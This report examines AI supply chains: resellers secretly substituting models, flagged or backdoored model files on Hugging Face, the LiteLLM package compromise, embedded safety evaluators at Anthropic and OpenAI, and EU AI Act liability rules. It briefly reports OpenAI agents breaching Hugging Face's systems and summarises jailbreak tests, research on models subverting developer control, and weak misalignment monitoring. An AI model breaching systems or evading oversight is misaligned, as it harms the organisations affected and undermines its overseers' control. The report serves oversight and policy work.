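| GPT-5-mini | Loose match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Loose match | Match | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Loose match | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

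Some of the failures seem to come from substituting a cheaper model. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its replies resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored within two points of the official GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but fell 11 points short on AIME, a maths competition. A customer who tested Service H only on GPQA could easily have missed the swap.

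Other failures make less sense as fraud. Service H's GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5, and service A's GPT-4o-mini resembled GPT-4o, even though the larger models are more expensive. The two "GPT-5" endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B are also puzzling, because they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. A model with nine billion weights could hardly come that close to GPT-5 in competition maths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform as well as the original on standard tests, but it seems more likely that these services switched between models or that the fingerprint was wrong.

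The fingerprint identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, even though its medical score had collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The scores fell by almost the same amount at all three, so a shared technical fault is also possible. Eleven of the 17 services use open-source gateway software, mostly One API or its offshoot New API. If these three are among them, a setting lost in that software could have accidentally caused the collapse.

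Zhang and colleagues take a lower score to show only that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. They treat a fingerprint that matches another specific model as evidence of substitution, though not proof. If a service sells that endpoint under the original name, they call this a "deceptive model claim", but the phrase describes the mismatch, not the operator's intent. They did not ask the operators to explain, because asking might have changed the behaviour they were measuring. Proof of intent would have to come from other evidence, such as a service's routing configuration or internal messages.

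### Flagged models in other people's software

A company can also pass on a tampered component without knowing it. Some model files, including those in Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads them. Hugging Face works with security companies that scan the models it hosts and flag the dangerous ones. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced where 16,977 flagged models had gone, using a list from the security company Protect AI's database as of January 2026. The list covers files that may run harmful code on loading, models with hidden backdoors, and models with unsafe operations that run during use.

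The researchers searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them in 5,040 projects. They also found 419 models that other people had made by fine-tuning a flagged model (training it further on new data). Scanners had flagged 43 of these as well. Another 1,239 projects were web applications hosted on Hugging Face, which the public can use directly.

One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 of the web applications. One project, the automation tool Activepieces, calls the model in a plugin and distributes that code in ready-to-run software packages. The model had also been fine-tuned into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format.

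The warning stays on the original model's page. A program downloads a model by name, so the program's developer may never look at that page again, and the application's users have no reason to know it exists. Most of the 24 fine-tuned models had not been scanned themselves. For ordinary software, tools such as Dependabot compare a project's components with lists of known vulnerabilities and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature.

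Developers could check a model when their program loads it, but few seem to. In 1,156 Python files, Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of code that verified a model's origin or integrity. They identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its weakness. In 553 of them, either the loading function had no suitable safeguard, or it had one that the developer had not used or had switched off. Nguyen and colleagues recommend putting warnings into shared download functions so that developers would see them at the time of use.

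These figures measure exposure and do not show that anyone carried out an attack. A program may name a model without ever loading it, and a flagged model may not be malicious. For example, Hugging Face made the flagged model with the most references for testing software.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a free library and gateway that lets a program call more than 100 model APIs in one format. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system. Attackers had planted credential-stealing code in Trivy, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that the build system always fetched the latest version without checking its integrity. According to the news site LWN, the stolen credentials included a LiteLLM developer's login for PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages.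 On 24 March the attackers used that login to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malicious code searched for, including cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys. A gateway is an attractive target because it may hold keys to several API providers at once. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the two versions. LiteLLM reports a shorter exposure of about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts fewer downloads, 46,996 in 46 minutes.

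LiteLLM's developers were in the best position to prevent the attack, since they could have pinned Trivy to a version they had checked. They could also have noticed that PyPI was offering releases that their build system had not produced and that had no matching version on GitHub. API providers would probably have seen nothing unusual until somebody used a stolen key, and even then the key would have been valid.

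FutureSearch, a deployer that uses LiteLLM to reach models from many API providers, discovered the malware after about 11,000 runaway processes froze an engineer's laptop. The engineer used Claude Code to find the cause, and the company alerted PyPI and LiteLLM. The engineer had not deliberately installed the new version. FutureSearch's timeline shows that a code editor had started a tool that depended on LiteLLM, and this tool fetched the poisoned version six minutes after its upload. Malware that used less of the machine's capacity might have gone unnoticed for longer.

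Deployers could also have avoided the attack without detecting it. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it specifies exact versions of its components. But FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted a poisoned version. PyPI advises programmers to set their tools to ignore releases less than a few days old, which would have kept out the poisoned versions in this case.

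### Safety research on unverified endpoints

Researchers who measure a model's safety through a shadow API may get results that differ from the official model's. Zhang and colleagues used four known jailbreaks to send harmful requests to the three shadow APIs and the official APIs, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90, where higher is more harmful, and the shadow APIs scored about 0.67, so a researcher using any of the three would have thought the model safer than it was.

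Under a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini instead scored higher at service A than at the official API, with 0.04 against 0.02 on one set of requests and 0.05 against 0.01 on a second. These differences are small enough that chance might explain them. Gemini's lower scores are harder to attribute to chance, because they appeared at all three services, under every jailbreak and on both sets of requests. If a score is too low, a deployer may decide that a model needs fewer safeguards, and if it is too high, other researchers may spend time on an attack that does not work on the official model.

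It is unclear how many published results are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 services, and the 2024 papers they started their search from predate GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Those papers may have used exactly the models that were paid for, but neither the researchers nor their readers can now check.

For future work, Zhang and colleagues recommend official access wherever possible. Researchers who cannot get it could ask a co-author in a supported country to run the queries, or run an open model themselves. Anyone who still uses a shadow API should keep the raw answers, publish the endpoint's address and the dates of use, and test the API both before and during the study. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had changed between passing and failing, although some were borderline and may have changed by chance. Researchers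 need to test behaviour as well as identity, since all three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed the fingerprint check. For papers already published, Zhang and colleagues estimate that rerunning the experiments would cost roughly $2,000 to $2,500 per paper, most of it for a week of a researcher's time.

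## What does each party know, and what must an auditor be shown?

Many questions about an AI product are easy for one party to answer and hard for everyone else. For example, a researcher who paid for a shadow API cannot tell which model answered, but the operator could look it up. Open weights only partly solve this problem, as Neumann and Singh point out, because an auditor can inspect the model and still not know what the software around it does to a request.

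The table assumes that the developer, API provider and deployer are separate companies.

| Information | Who holds it | Who else needs it | What usually reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and test results | Developer | API provider, to check its own set-up; deployer, to judge whether the tests resemble its use | Published summaries, often with few details of the set-up |
| Serving configuration | API provider | Developer, to check that its model runs as intended; deployer, to know whether the developer's results apply | Manual pages on the settings customers can change, and little about the rest |
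| System prompts | Whoever wrote them | Anyone testing the finished product | API provider receives the deployer's prompt with each request; deployer rarely sees what others add |
| User logs | Deployer, and API provider for as long as it keeps them | Developer, to find failures that its tests missed | Little or nothing, unless the developer runs the API |
| Incidents | Whoever notices first, often a user | All three parties | Complaints going up, and explanations coming down, sometimes weeks later |
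| Context of use | Deployer | Developer and API provider, to choose relevant tests and safeguards | Whatever the system prompt happens to reveal |

### Documentation and change notices

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that a deployer that rents a model through a cloud company has a contract with that company but may have none with the developer. If the furniture shop wants to know whether the developer tested the model on refund disputes, it may have to ask the cloud company to pass on the question. There can be further layers. A company that builds on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT, is two steps from the developer, and Microsoft itself may lack full information about the model.

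Documentation also goes out of date. A company may fine-tune a model only once, but the files a chatbot searches can change every day. Deployers therefore need to hear what has changed, when and on which endpoints, preferably early enough to rerun their own tests. Companies tend to announce the changes they expect customers to notice, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort. Few would think to announce a routine load-balancing change, although one such change made Anthropic's misrouting much worse.

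The most drastic change for a deployer is losing access to the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, a financial technology start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 downstream accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form.

A developer can have good reasons to cut off a deployer at once, such as suspected fraud, and explaining exactly what raised the suspicion could help a real fraudster avoid detection next time. But the developer could still say which rule it believes the deployer broke and name a person to contact. The deployer knows what it was using the model for and the developer knows why it acted, but a web form is a poor way for them to share this while the deployer's customers are waiting. An auditor of a company in Belo's position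 would want to know, before any cutoff, whether the company could switch to another model and whether it had tested that model with its own prompts and tools.

### Logs and incident reports

Information about failures has to go from the deployer back to the developer. When the developer does not run the API, as with Claude on Bedrock, the deployer may have the only complete record of a failure, including the documents its software retrieved and what the software did with the model's answer.

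If the furniture shop reports only that the chatbot mistakenly promised a refund, the developer can do little. A useful report would give the time, the endpoint, the request ID, the settings and the exact text, without the customer's personal details. Some suppliers could not take part in such reporting because they do not know they are in the chain. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that calls a search engine, whose operator may not know that its results feed into a sensitive decision.

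### Which configuration did the developer test?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, publish test results in *system cards*, which accompany a model's release, and in announcements about particular risks. A deployer can rely on the results only if it knows how the developer set up the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives results and some of the set-up for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

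One test used 600 requests, half of them harmful (such as attempts to create election misinformation) and half legitimate. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which means about one failure. In longer simulated conversations, where a bad actor works step by step towards manipulating public opinion, the rates were 94% and 90%. Anthropic says the deployed models run with additional monitoring and its system prompt, which further reduce the risk. This implies that the conversation test did not include those protections.

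Another test illustrates how much the configuration can matter. Anthropic examined whether models could plan and run an influence campaign on their own. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic ran the test without safeguards to measure raw ability, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks.

A deployer that builds its own product on the API may end up with something quite different from Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product:

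| Element | Anthropic's account | A deployer's product |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Claude.ai adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation | The deployer's own prompt, which may not mention politics |
| Filters and monitoring | Automated classifiers look for signs of abuse, and a team investigates | Depends on who runs the API and what the deployer adds |
| Web search | Claude can find recent information when search is on | Only if the deployer provides search |
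| Election banner | Claude.ai shows a link to a voter information service | Only if the deployer builds one |
| Effort setting | Not stated | The deployer's choice, or the current default |

Anthropic has published the method and data for its political-bias evaluation, so a deployer could repeat the evaluation with its own prompt and tools. For most other risks, the deployer would have to devise its own test of the whole product. Davis and colleagues cite a count of measures for responsible AI in which more than 57% assess the model and only 3% assess the full system.

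### The chatbot election test

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) and a developer disagreed publicly about this kind of difference. IFPG commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions that voters might ask. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives the October results. Of the answers about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

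Anthropic's spokesperson replied that IFPG had conducted part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had separately compared Claude's responses through the API and the web interface and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. The banner and the instructions on neutrality are part of Claude.ai, and an API request uses web search only if the tester has switched it on. Without search, Claude answers from its training data, which may predate a change in the deadlines. An older election notice from Anthropic also lists different controls for different ways of accessing Claude: modified prompts on Claude.ai, audits of how customers use Anthropic's own API, and joint work with AWS and Google on their clouds.

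But the objection explains the errors only if the missing safeguards would have prevented them. Instructions on neutrality would be unlikely to correct a wrong date. A banner would give the voter a link to the right date but leave the wrong one in the answer, so its value depends on whether the testers scored only the text or the whole screen. Search is the safeguard most likely to make a difference. In Anthropic's tests in April, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used it for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, respectively, but Claude can search and still give a wrong answer.

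To settle the matter, an outsider would need IFPG's questions and raw answers, and the Claude version and settings used for each answer, especially whether search was on. They would also need the details of the web comparison, including its size and what IFPG counted as "comparable". Suppose the true error rate is one in three through the API and one in five on the web. With 50 answers from each route, the expected gap of 13 points is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so IFPG could easily have concluded that the error rates were equal. With 300 answers from each, the gap would be about 3.7 standard errors and hard to miss.

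Anthropic would need to name the safeguards it had in mind and state which run on Claude.ai, on its API and on the cloud platforms. It could also disclose the system prompt and search settings that Claude.ai used in October. Either side could then put the same questions to Claude.ai and the API on the same day, and add the safeguards to the API one at a time to see which reduced the errors. None of this would require Anthropic to reveal how it trained Claude.

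Meta and Google raised similar objections to a 2024 test in which more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics judged five models' answers for the AI Democracy Projects and Proof News. The testers found more than half of the answers inaccurate. Meta responded that they had used Llama 2, a model for developers. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta put the same questions to its public product, Meta AI, and said that most responses directed users to official sources. Google said in Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* that the testers had reached Gemini through an API and a third-party service instead of the consumer app.

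The companies were right that an API test does not measure their consumer products. Such a test is still relevant to deployers, who build on the API and might assume that the safeguards come with the model. For example, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that it had built voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works into ChatGPT. A newspaper building a voting assistant on OpenAI's API would have to check whether the assistant gets the same information. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares the companies' election safeguards but does not test how effective they are.

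### Reasons for withholding information

Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A full description of an abuse filter would help people evade it. User logs contain private conversations, and a deployer that sent them all to the model's developer to improve the model might break promises to its customers.

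Schnurr warns that compulsory sharing may lead suppliers to stop offering models and tools for sensitive uses such as medicine if they find the demands for information uncertain or excessive. It is hard to judge how likely this is. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter demands, although the views are Schnurr's own.

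Trade secrets are the most awkward of these reasons, because the same information may be valuable to a rival and necessary for judging a risk. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person familiar with past evaluations said this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Two proposals were to have company staff watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once.

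These are mostly reasons against publishing information, and weaker reasons against showing it to an auditor in confidence. How much an auditor needs to see also depends on the question. Suppose the furniture chatbot has promised refunds that the shop's policy forbids. The shop would need to show the auditor the conversation, the retrieved documents, and the system prompt and filter settings in use that day. The API provider would have to show the request as it arrived, the full text the model received after the chat template was applied, the settings the provider actually used, and any recent changes. The developer could supply the template and settings it intended, and the configuration used for its published scores.

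The auditor would also need a shared request identifier to match the records. Without the API provider's records, the auditor could not tell whether the model ignored the returns policy or never received it. The auditor would not need the model's weights or training data to answer that question, but they could matter for other questions, such as whether training taught the model to deceive its users.

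### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

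Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's assurance that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access have fewer rights. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

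OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, in a six-week pilot that it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
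- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire is analysing the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the conditions that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can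 say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Critics consider this much less than the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may talk to, and that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, says in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restriction on interviews seems the more serious one, because an assessor may not know what to ask for until an employee mentions it.

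Evaluators also need time. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers had a total of six days on site to investigate. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered those agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

### What the public version leaves out

METR has several times been able to compare what a developer published with what the developer withheld. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of a risk report. In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk reporting. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

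*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a subtler difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

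METR then published its own assessment of the speed-up on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

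### Cloud platforms and deployers

Neither company's arrangement appears to extend to the rest of the supply chain. Anthropic excludes customer data, which presumably includes the furniture shop's prompts and conversations, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR could learn a great deal about how Anthropic tests and monitors Claude without learning how Claude behaves in any deployer's product.

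A developer alone also could not give an auditor access to the whole chain. For Claude on Bedrock, an evaluator would have to ask AWS for the serving configuration and any logs. An auditor would need permission from both the shop and the cloud company to follow one refund request from the chat window to the model and back, and the developer's agreement with METR provides neither permission.

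## Who is responsible when something goes wrong between parties?

Different parties can be responsible for the same fault under regulations, liability law and contracts. Regulations set duties that an authority enforces, usually with fines. Liability law determines who must compensate an injured person, and contracts often determine which company bears the cost in the end.

### Roles in the EU AI Act

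The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An AI Act provider is therefore not the same as an API provider. Anthropic is the AI Act provider of its models. The furniture shop is probably an AI Act provider too, because it built its chatbot and runs it under its own name. If it had bought a finished chatbot from a software company, it would be a deployer.

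The Act has no separate role for a company that only serves somebody else's model. Such a company usually counts as a third party that supplies components or services.

Most of the Act's duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or education. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts, or are themselves regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Act provider of a high-risk system must carry out a *conformity assessment* before selling it, to check that it meets requirements such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The furniture chatbot is not high-risk, so most of these rules would not help a customer with a torn cushion.

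### When the duties move downstream

Article 25 covers companies that change role. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the AI Act provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market (a contract can still allocate the obligations differently);
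- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A company can change a system's purpose without altering the software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that sends a general-purpose assistant a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company thereby becomes the provider of a recruitment system under the AI Act. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if HR staff use the assistant only to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves.

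A *substantial modification* is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Companies therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the original assessment, so that they can make more changes later without a new assessment. In another of Schnurr's examples, a vendor replaces the model in its recruitment software with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor planned for it.

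An update by the model's developer is harder to classify. Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. On a literal reading, a developer that updates a model behind an API could therefore become the AI Act provider of recruitment software it has never seen. That would be a strange result, and Schnurr leaves open how model updates relate to the systems built on them.

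Risk can change even when nobody has made a substantial modification. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor improves its estimates for elderly patients, following a plan that its conformity assessment already covered. The alarm system now receives risk scores unlike those its own vendor tested it on, so it may perform worse. Article 25 assigns responsibility based on who modified a system, but the first vendor improved its own product and followed the rules.

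When another company becomes the provider of an AI system under the AI Act, the original provider has to help it. Since an amendment in July 2026, this help explicitly includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of service might be enough to do that.

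According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines would not let a company rely on terms that rule out high-risk uses if its marketing or examples promote them. The draft concerns whether the original system is itself high-risk, so a company that rules out recruitment in its terms but advertises CV screening could have the full set of duties rather than only a duty to help.

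### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the AI Act provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but general-purpose models do not qualify. If somebody built a high-risk system from Kimi K2 and vLLM, the exemption would cover vLLM's maintainers but not Moonshot, even though anyone can download Kimi K2 without contacting Moonshot.

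The rule fits badly when a deployer reaches the developer through a cloud company and has no contract with the developer. In the companion paper on information sharing, Schnurr recommends that each company deal with its direct supplier, which then asks its own supplier, and so on up the chain. The duty would bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This is practical because a recruitment company cannot negotiate with every website its AI agent might visit. But Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 mostly doesn't cover what companies further up the chain owe one another. The developer might then have to explain an update only if its contract with the cloud company required it.

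### What developers must tell companies that build on their models

Article 53 requires the AI Act provider of a general-purpose model to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. This applies whether or not the finished product is high-risk. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them as including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

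Annex XII does not mention the settings a developer used to get its published test scores, or notice of changes in the model's behaviour. A company could receive everything on the list and still not learn that Moonshot's servers rewrote tool-call IDs before passing them to Kimi K2. Article 53 has the broader aim of giving these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer that knew about such a dependency and left it out would be taking a legal risk, although no court has yet settled how much that aim requires.

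Open models are exempt from this duty if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution, and the developer publishes the weights and information on architecture and usage. The exemption does not cover models that pose *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models. Published weights do not make up for all the missing documentation, as the faults with Kimi K2 on vLLM showed.

### Modified models and the one-third criterion

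A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version under the AI Act. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this depends mainly on *training compute*, the number of calculations used in training. The company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is then 10²⁴ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning this model on a billion tokens would take

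6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That is about 1/2,400 of the threshold. To reach it, the company would need to train on some 2.4 trillion tokens, which few companies other than the large developers could afford.

If a company cannot know or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the guidelines set fixed thresholds instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. These are a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). The fine-tuning in the example would still use only about an eightieth of the lower threshold.

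Changing a system prompt or reconfiguring an output filter uses no training compute, because neither changes the model's weights. However many such changes a company makes, they will never add up to a third of any model's training compute. They can still matter a great deal. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep its answers short lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%, and removing a filter could have much worse effects.

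The European Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models without excessive paperwork. Even a company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new training data, unless the model poses systemic risk. The threshold seems reasonable for deciding who should document a model, but it is a poor guide to who might have caused a fault.

Changes to prompts and filters can matter under the separate test for substantial modifications. Schnurr lists reconfigured filters and system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that could affect a high-risk system's compliance. A changed prompt might therefore require a new conformity assessment for recruitment software, while the same change to the furniture chatbot would trigger neither test.

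### What already applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers all of Article 25.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 53, documentation for companies building on a model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
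| Fines for breaches of Article 53 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 25, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 25, for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay therefore covers the transfer of the provider's role, the original provider's duty to help, and the written agreements with suppliers. The dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

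The same regulation strengthened Article 25 by making breaches of two duties, to help a new provider and to make written agreements, punishable under the Act by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It also allows the Commission to limit Article 25 duties for some regulated products if other EU laws already give equivalent protection.

The high-risk rules will mostly not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Companies may argue about whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change, as they may about what counts as a substantial modification.

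The European Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle some of these arguments, although they will not bind the courts. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) left the obligations of AI Act providers and deployers to later guidelines. In June, Schnurr described the guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain as still in development.

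### Compensation in the EU

People can claim compensation for some kinds of harm under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, but not under the AI Act. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. The damage has to be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes, so a broken promise of a refund does not qualify.

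A company that makes a defective component, such as software, is liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and neither can exclude this liability by contract. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A developer could therefore argue that its model was sound and the deployer's system prompt caused the harm.

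Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if the company fails to do so. This gives companies a reason to keep the records an auditor would need.

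### Workday and Air Canada

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be liable for decisions its customers make with its product. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

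In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Mobley v. Workday to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The judge found that Mobley, a job applicant, had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to the software the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge saw no reason in anti-discrimination law to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to a person. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

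In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held a deployer liable for what its chatbot told a customer. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly answered that he could apply for the reduction after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, and pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected this defence. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot, and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

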